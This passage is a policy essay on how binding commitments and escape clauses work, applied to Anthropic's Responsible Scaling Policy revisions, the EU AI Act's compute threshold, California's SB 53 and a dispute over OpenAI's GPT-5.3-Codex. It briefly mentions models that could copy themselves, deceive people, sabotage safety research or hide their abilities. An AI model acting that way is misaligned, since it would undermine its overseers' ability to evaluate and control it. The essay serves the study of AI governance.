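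A standard may also last because it is good enough. The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard a famous example of an inferior standard that people could not escape. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that there was little sound evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was faster. Similarly, to show that an industry has kept an old test too long, critics need evidence that another test would be better by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of changing, including the loss of comparisons with earlier results.

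### What rigidity is for

Some resistance helps people learn. Gaboardi (2025), in *Collective Beliefs and the Nature of Scientific Knowledge*, agrees with Gilbert that commitments make scientists conservative but denies that this stops knowledge from growing. He draws on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who called routine work within an accepted framework "normal science". Trusting the framework lets scientists study a narrow set of problems in depth, which is how they find results it cannot explain. If such results persist, scientists begin to question the framework. Schindler, in *Normal Science*, argues that this commitment isn't dogmatic, since scientists have good evidence for the framework and deal with anomalies pragmatically. Lakatos defended the hard core of a research programme for similar reasons.

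This defence works for a safety threshold only if people use the threshold to look for anomalies. Scientists doing normal science run into the limits of their framework because they keep trying to extend and refine it. A company that only applies its threshold to each new release may learn very little about whether the threshold is in the right place.

Economists have a different argument for rigidity, which doesn't depend on learning. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. People who believe the announcement will build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is better than letting them flood, and anyone who foresees this will build there anyway. The government ends up with the houses and the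 cost of the defences, even though it made the best choice available at each point. It would have done better if it had been unable to go back on its announcement.

A government that has promised low inflation can raise employment somewhat by allowing slightly more inflation than people expect. But people come to expect this and set wages and prices accordingly, so inflation is higher and employment is no better. A company that has promised to withhold a dangerous AI model faces a similar temptation when the model is finished and a rival is about to release one. If employees, customers and regulators expect the company to break its promise, they will not rely on it.

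Kydland and Prescott's argument for a binding rule doesn't help if the rule turns out to rest on a bad forecast. Susanne Lohmann dealt with this problem in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but it can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. The best penalty is large enough to stop the government from interfering whenever it is tempted, but small enough to let it act in an extreme situation. The banker knows this and gives way just enough in extreme situations to avoid an override. An escape clause can therefore affect policy even if nobody ever uses it. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law had such a clause, which let the government set aside the goal of stable prices for up to a year, but only by a formal public order.

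### How much an override should cost

Lohmann's idea can apply to any institution with a model and a rule. Suppose that following a model with an error of size e does e² of damage, so doubling the error quadruples the damage. Managers who override the rule avoid this damage. They also gain 4 from whatever tempts them to override, such as the profit from an early release, even if the model is right. They override when e² + 4 exceeds the override cost.

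| Override cost | When managers override | Most damage they will put up with |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Always | None |
| 5 | When the error is above 1 | 1 |
| 100 | When the error is above about 9.8 | 96 |

Suppose managers would gain 4 by breaking a rule even when the model behind it is accurate. If the penalty for breaking the rule is 3, it never constrains them, and they have complete discretion despite the written rule. If the penalty is 5, they ignore small errors in the model and respond to larger ones. If it is 100, they keep to the rule through almost any error, including one that does 96 of damage.

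The burden an institution places on overriding a rule should equal the benefit that tempts managers to override it plus the harm to people who relied on it. The first part cancels the temptation, and the second makes managers take account of the harm. In this example the temptation is worth 4, so the burden should be 5 if an override does 1 unit of harm. Managers will then override the rule only when its error does more damage than the override would. An institution that makes overrides much harder than this is protecting its model from justified criticism.

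Temptation varies, however. If it rises from 4 to 20 just before an important release, an override cost of 5 has no effect. The institution could raise the cost to 21, but then in ordinary times managers would keep to the rule until the error passed about 4.1. It might do better to set a higher cost when temptation is greatest, for instance by requiring outside approval for any change within a few months of a release. Managers may also exaggerate the error to themselves. If the true error is 0 but they believe it is 2, they think an override is worth 8 and will go ahead despite the cost of 5.

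Making a rule hard to override can also tempt assessors to avoid finding that an AI model has crossed the threshold, since the company can then still release it. In the earlier calculation, the stricter rule raises C, so assessors want stronger evidence before they declare a crossing. A very strict rule may therefore lead to fewer overrides and fewer findings without improving safety. To prevent this, the company has to make changing the method or repeating the test after an unwelcome result as hard as openly overriding the rule.

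## Capability thresholds in AI company safety frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight times since September 2023. It has published every version, along with an unusually frank account of which assumptions turned out to be wrong. The policy is therefore the best-documented case of an AI company basing a commitment on forecasts and then changing the commitment. It is harder to tell how much of the change came from learning that the forecasts were wrong and how much from expecting the commitment to become expensive.

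### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's framework (2023) borrowed its structure from the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It set out AI Safety Levels, each with stricter precautions than the one below. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 was for models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.

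Anthropic wrote that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. It expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

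A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower a model's level if, for example, defences against attacks had improved, but not because rivals had released equally dangerous models. The fact that other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

This plan relied on several forecasts. Anthropic expected its tests to give warning before a model needed the next level of precautions. It also expected that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade others. When it announced the third version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had planned to use such evidence, for example that a model could help someone produce a biological weapon, to urge rivals and governments to act.

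The remaining forecast was that Anthropic could build the safeguards it required of itself. In 2023 it warned that the higher levels might need technical breakthroughs. It was more confident in Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which described the required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The company hoped that by the time the most advanced models arrived, governments would see the danger and help.

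If all this had come true, a pause would have done Anthropic fairly little harm, because clear test results would have given its rivals a reason to pause too.

### Tests that could not settle the question

Anthropic first applied level 3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model could help an amateur make a weapon. Its policy required the company to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" unless staff could show that the model was well below it. The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic found that it could put them in place at reasonable cost, so the forecast about safeguards was right at this level.

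Anthropic says its models have entered a "zone of ambiguity" over biological risk. They pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, since a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work.

A biology test becomes less useful for identifying dangerous models as more harmless models pass it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 50% chance of being dangerous before it is tested, and that every dangerous model passes. If only 10% of harmless models also pass, a model that passes has a 91% chance of being dangerous. Once harmless models are good enough at biology for 90% of them to pass, that chance is only 53%.

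To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large trial in a wet lab, where people work with real samples. It called these results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models become available before such studies finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial with the same problem. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. About 5% of those with AI models completed the whole sequence, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. AI companies had released stronger models by the time the results appeared.

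In Cohen's terms, Anthropic had accepted that its model was dangerous without needing to believe it. This was enough to decide what its own staff should do, but it gave nobody else a reason to follow. A rival or legislator that had not made this commitment would want evidence of danger, and Anthropic could show only that it lacked evidence of safety. Anthropic itself wrote that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by the whole industry. The precautionary rule that made the policy workable inside the company therefore made it much less persuasive to outsiders.

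### Smaller revisions before the large one

Some of the earlier revisions corrected the policy much as a forecaster corrects a forecast. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that the self-copying abilities it had listed in 2023 would not need level 3 precautions. It turned the threshold for them into a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically trigger safeguards.

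Other revisions followed failures to comply. Anthropic's public page about the policy (2026) lists several failures from the first year. Staff finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the company extended the testing interval to six months. The first version also required a sixfold margin of scale between tested models and the threshold. Staff had no way to establish this margin with confidence, so they relied on rough predictions, and the new version asked only for informal forecasts.

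These explanations are reasonable, since the three-month interval left little time to improve the tests. The sixfold margin was a forecast of what evaluators could measure, and it was wrong. Still, in both cases the company missed its own standard and then relaxed it.

Anthropic made two more changes shortly before level 3 took effect. In 2023 it had promised to define its tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, though it added some higher thresholds in the same update. Then in May 2025, the month it first applied level 3, it narrowed the level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a general method of defeating the safeguards was more likely to cause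 this than theft by an employee.

That may well be right, but when a company revises a standard just before having to meet it, outsiders have little way of telling whether it is correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure. Making the standard harder to override near a release would address this problem.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026. It gave three reasons: the zone of ambiguity, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and higher-level safeguards that one company might be unable to provide. For the last, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

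Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* combined a view of what safety required, a promise about what the company would do, and a way of judging how dangerous its models were. Version 3.0 (2026) separated these. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, which set out what it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low, but it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It lists its own aims as "public goals" in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades itself on them. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, estimating the danger from its current models and explaining whether their benefits justify it.

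Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with commitments that depend on its competitors. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets out these commitments for models past the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its precautions are as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to hurry.

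Anthropic left that case out deliberately. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. By May 2025, a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk openly and press the US government to regulate.

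Under the 2025 text, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress would have required, "at minimum", protection against theft of the model by state-level attackers. Version 3.0 makes comparable protection a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans at that point to complete ambitious security research projects, record and monitor all critical development work, and publish what it finds.

The Roadmap's goals do have substance, though. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal from February 2026 to find ways round the company's biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027, expressed moderate confidence and said how it would judge the result. It declared the goal met in October, after comparing its automated system with several months of outside submissions. This standard is clearer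 than many in the old policy. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and meeting one goal doesn't show how the company will treat a goal it misses. The policy says only that the company will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it.

### Defining an acceleration

Anthropic worries about AI that automates AI research because all the other dangers might then arrive very quickly. It has had more trouble defining a threshold for this capability than for any other.

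| Date | What would count as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic (lower threshold), or can dramatically speed up AI progress (higher threshold) |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
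| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that "progress" means AI's overall abilities and not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration |

In 2025 Anthropic quantified the higher threshold. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing another factor of 2.8 a year and improvements made after training another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of such progress in a single year, whether observed or projected, which is a gain of 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

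One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of its framework without that threshold. Anthropic had already decided to publish a sabotage risk report for every clearly stronger model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so it was not simply avoiding the consequences. But removing the threshold also meant that the public lost a warning sign that might soon have appeared.

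The July 2026 revision addressed whether the threshold should count as met if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was no faster than before. Anthropic decided that it should not. Suppose abilities had been growing 9-fold a year, and that growth would have slowed to 3-fold without AI's help but stays at 9-fold with it. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because a 9-fold gain would take two years at 3-fold a year. But progress is no faster than before, and Anthropic saw no strong reason to expect a runaway acceleration in such a case.

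This makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration. Someone more worried about humans losing track of research that AI now does would set the threshold elsewhere. Under either definition, staff also need to know how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### A threshold met by expectation

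Outsiders began to check these judgements in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report on automated research and thought the evidence there did not adequately support the conclusion. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought showed little because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August led to a closer dispute. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic put the acceleration in research progress at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unpublished version. Nobody can measure research progress to within 2%, so the evidence could not show which side of the threshold the company was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it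 plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, concluded from METR's public findings that they had.

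On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that the threshold had been met, shortly after telling investors that this might be imminent. Zinner reports that the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

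A company has good reason to decide in advance, because measurements of progress describe research that has already happened, and waiting for them may mean acting too late. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Readers know that Anthropic expects a dramatic acceleration, but they can't assess its reasons. If the acceleration doesn't happen, they may not be able to tell whether the expectation was mistaken or the company prevented what it predicted.

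### Correction or retreat

Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments before joining Anthropic, worked on the 2026 rewrite and defended it. He argued that a promise to stop puts pressure on a company to conclude that its models have not crossed a threshold, or that its safeguards are good enough. Staff who thought a pause would be pointless or ruinous would be tempted to interpret unclear evidence in whichever way avoided one. As an Anthropic employee married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Karnofsky has an interest in the company's reputation, but he was also well placed to see such pressure.

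His argument fits the cost-of-finding model, in which assessors demand stronger evidence when a finding would be more burdensome. It also fits the sequence of events. Anthropic treated a model as over the biological threshold when the safeguards were manageable, and it declared the research threshold met after removing the most burdensome consequences. But this is weak evidence, because the research declaration could have other explanations. The models had improved greatly by November 2026, METR had just published its findings, and a company selling shares can face legal trouble for omitting important facts.

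Even if Karnofsky is right about the pressure, Anthropic could have relieved it without dropping the promise, by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. It has taken some steps in that direction. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its shareholders, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee, still make the final judgement.

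*Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was dropping its flagship safety pledge, and critics thought the company had broken its word. Strictly speaking, that charge is too strong, because Anthropic had said from the start that it would update the policy, and it followed its own procedure to change the promise. But the critics can reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing is hard, and that Anthropic withdrew this one as that time approached. The company had even anticipated the argument about rivals in 2023 and rejected it.

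People had also relied on the pause commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to explain their choice to the employers they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. Any who joined because of the pause commitment had particular reason to feel let down when Anthropic dropped it.

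In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI concluded that a company does better to admit its limits than to hold on to promises it won't keep. It valued the transparency of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything comparable.

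The rewrite corrected failed forecasts, but it also weakened a norm by dropping the requirement to pause, which Anthropic could have kept. Experience had shown that fixed tests would not give clear answers. That justified replacing lists of tests with a requirement to argue the case for safety, but it did not justify dropping the pause, because the old policy already had a workable rule for unclear results, which Anthropic had followed in May 2025. The failure to persuade others is more relevant, since a company that pauses alone may achieve less than it had hoped. But the main argument for dropping the pause was a new forecast that rivals would race ahead and make the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen".

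That forecast may be correct. If so, a company that wanted only to reduce overall risk should not have kept the promise. But others could then no longer count on the company to stop, which is a loss, by Kydland and Prescott's argument, even when each later decision is the best available.

Later that year, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is close to part of what it had promised in 2023, and it suggests that the company was still concerned after the rule had ended. Amodei presents Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation. Rivals and customers have less reason to rely on a voluntary pause, because the company can end it whenever it changes its mind.

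### Who may change the policy

Under the text in force in December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must record the differences in a change log and publish the new version by the day it takes effect. In 2025 it had promised to publish changes before they took effect. The clause sets no waiting period and no standard for what evidence would justify a change.

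Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, after the company had declared the research threshold met and paused releases. Several updates since February changed the policy's substance. The late April update strengthened the Trust and the July update redefined the research threshold, as described above. The July update also let the company share fully unredacted Risk Reports with as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. In May the company rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, making it harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model must now replace expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people have, rather than just give a team significant help. But the weapons no longer have to be far worse than COVID-19, only comparable to it.

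Other companies have provided for revision differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some precautions as recommendations for the industry collectively, and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This made its commitment conditional a year before Anthropic did the same.

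OpenAI's conditions are the most useful of these, because a critic can ask whether the company met each one. Google DeepMind at least gave its warning from the beginning, so fewer people could have relied on an unconditional promise. But each company decides for itself whether its rivals' behaviour justifies a change. At Anthropic, the two people who decide whether a Risk Report is adequate also propose changes to the thresholds, so they could respond to an inconvenient result by proposing a new definition.

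## Forecasts written into law

An AI company that finds its own threshold inconvenient can propose a new one. Legislators can limit that freedom by writing the prediction into law. The European Union (EU) attached duties to the amount of computation used in training, which is supposed to predict dangerous abilities. California lets each large developer write its own safety framework but penalises those that don't follow theirs.

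### Computation as a stand-in for ability

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, attributes such risks to "particularly high capabilities" and defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, so legislators used computation as "one of the relevant approximations". They wanted thresholds to be "strong predictors" of what a model can do and how much risk it poses.

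There was good evidence for the link between training computation and performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, cites scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the two. Developers can also estimate computation before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing many trade secrets. Because computation is expensive, rules based on it fall mainly on well-funded companies. Erben and colleagues consider it an imperfect proxy but the best one available before release.

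The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will.

In the same notice, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must be based on the model's capabilities. The Commission must reject the argument if the provider doesn't support it well enough, so uncertainty counts against the provider. Anthropic's rule of May 2025 worked similarly, except that Anthropic judged its own case.

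The timing makes the presumption harder to rebut. Developers buy and schedule computation long in advance, and Erben and colleagues estimate that developers would usually know one to three weeks before the final training run begins that a model will pass the threshold. A provider may therefore have to rebut the presumption, which is itself a forecast, using only its own forecast of the model's abilities, because there is no finished model to test.

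The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk, however much computation was used to train it, if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it considers factors such as the model's number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission needs the power to designate these models because the computation threshold misses some of them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that a model below the threshold might still pose systemic risks, for example because of its reach or its "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out longer tasks.

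The figure of 10²⁵ binds providers and the Commission differently. A provider that passes it without notifying anyone is at fault, like the shopper in Anscombe's example who departs from his list. If the figure no longer picks out the most advanced models, the figure is wrong, and the Commission should correct it as the detective would correct his record. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

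### Two reasons to move the figure

The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability, and raise it to keep covering only the most advanced ones. Suppose better algorithms make training 2.8 times as efficient each year, which was Anthropic's estimate for 2018 to 2024. After two years, a developer would need only about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that once took 10²⁵. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 25-fold over two years. A threshold that kept pace with the largest training runs would therefore have risen to 2.5 × 10²⁶, nearly 200 times as high as one that tracked a fixed level of ability.

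The definition in the preamble is a reason to raise the figure, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. The worry about risk is partly a reason to lower it. If a model with certain abilities could help someone build a weapon in 2024, an equally able model could still do so in 2026, even if it was much cheaper to train and no longer impressive. However, Erben and colleagues point out that society may adapt by then, for instance by using newer AI to defend against the older threat. They also think regulators can examine only a limited number of models thoroughly, which is a reason to raise the figure regardless of how well computation predicts danger.

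Adjusting the figure would not account for computation spent after training. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work on each question for longer, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. Article 51 counts only the computation used for training, which according to the preamble includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data before release. A company could let a finished model work ten times as long on every question, and perhaps solve much harder problems, without adding to the legal count.

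When a developer doesn't publish enough information about its training, Epoch AI estimates the computation from the model's test scores. It doesn't do this for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores may relate differently to training computation. Even for other models, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but Epoch's method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. Officials could use test scores to find suspicious cases, but not to prove that a provider had crossed the threshold.

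People can also disagree about what counts as training computation. If a company trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one, for example, it may be unclear whether the larger model's computation counts towards the small model's total. Erben and colleagues would count it if it contributes directly to the finished model, with stated exceptions. They warn that every such definition gives developers a reason to design models that technically comply but evade the rule's purpose. If developers do this, the rule will have made computation a worse predictor of ability than it was when legislators chose it.

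### How many models the figure covers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations was close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, about twice the threshold. The largest training run that Epoch knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 50 times the threshold. Epoch has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might exceed it. The newest models on its list date from about mid-2025, so the total is now higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast by GovAI, put the number at 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

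Erben and colleagues suggest that a computation threshold works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If that group has 15 models, the presumption was right for fewer than half of Epoch's 33 models and would be right for only 5% to 15% of those GovAI expects. The law lets providers rebut the presumption "exceptionally", but on these figures they would have grounds to try for most models.

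Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10²⁶. The change would therefore have excluded most of the models the law then covered, including two from the French company Mistral. It would also have been a temporary solution, because at fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow tenfold in less than a year and a half. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

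Another option is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that it moves automatically. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. But one company's unusually large run could then change every other company's obligations, and a developer planning next year's model wouldn't know whether it would exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that a threshold based on the general trend in large training runs would be more robust.

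By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal Commission document set out which secondary legislation to work on that year. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the computation threshold among the priorities, but *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) includes the criteria for designating models with systemic risk among the items the Commission set aside. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to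 an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

Legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged. Regulation 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes Articles 50 and 56 but not Article 51. The official text as of 27 July still has 10²⁵, and no amendment seems to have followed. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A provider that ignores an outdated threshold therefore risks a large penalty for the first time.

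The amendment procedure is too quick to explain the delay. The Commission can amend the figure itself, and the European Parliament and the member governments normally have three months to object, or six if either asks for longer. The largest training runs have recently been growing by about half every three months, so an amendment would still be reasonably current when it took effect. A better reason for caution is that companies need to know in advance which rules will apply to them.

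Raising the threshold would also make the Commission's power to designate models more important, because designation would be the only way to cover a dangerous model below the new threshold. The case for 10²⁶ is strong if officials are ready to use that power, but weaker if they raise the threshold and leave the work on designation for later.

### Making companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses computation mainly to decide which developers it covers. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. If the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework has to explain how the developer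 sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, which the law doesn't specify, and what the developer does when a model reaches them.

A court only has to determine what the framework required and whether the developer did it, not whether the developer's threshold marks real danger. In Hare's terms, the law makes companies play by the rules of a game they designed themselves. A cautious company can face penalties for conduct that would be legal for a company with a weaker framework.

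The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. The EU's 3% would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual revenue. Bad publicity and the cost of defending a case may well deter a Californian developer more than the fine does.

A developer may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. Poincaré similarly allowed his astronomer to change conventions if he told his listeners. The law doesn't require the reasons to be good. It penalizes a developer for breaking its framework without saying so, but there is very little penalty for weakening the framework openly.

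California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including the figure of 10²⁶, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can amend its figure without a new law but has no deadline for deciding whether to do so. Combining an annual deadline with the Commission's power would be better than either arrangement, because officials would have to defend the figure regularly and could correct it promptly.

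### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI and the group disagree about when the framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

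The Midas Project reads OpenAI's rule as requiring these safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity rating. GPT-5.3-Codex had that rating, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. If the group is right about both the rule and the missing safeguards, OpenAI broke its own rule, even if the model never does any harm.

OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model hadn't shown that ability, so the safeguards weren't necessary. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and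 that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, someone still has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that these couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, especially as an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led international tests of how well models complete tasks on their own. OpenAI's evidence may be enough if the framework requires safeguards only once a model has clearly shown autonomy, but too weak if it requires them unless a model clearly lacks it.

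A requirement that depends on two abilities makes some sense as a forecast, because a model that is good at hacking but can't work alone for long may be much less likely to cause damage against its developer's wishes. That is a reason to write the rule that way, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had done so. The timing of the clarification is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. When a company explains an unclear rule on the day it releases a model, it already knows which reading the model would satisfy. If courts accepted such explanations, developers could leave their frameworks vague and decide what they meant after seeing the test results.

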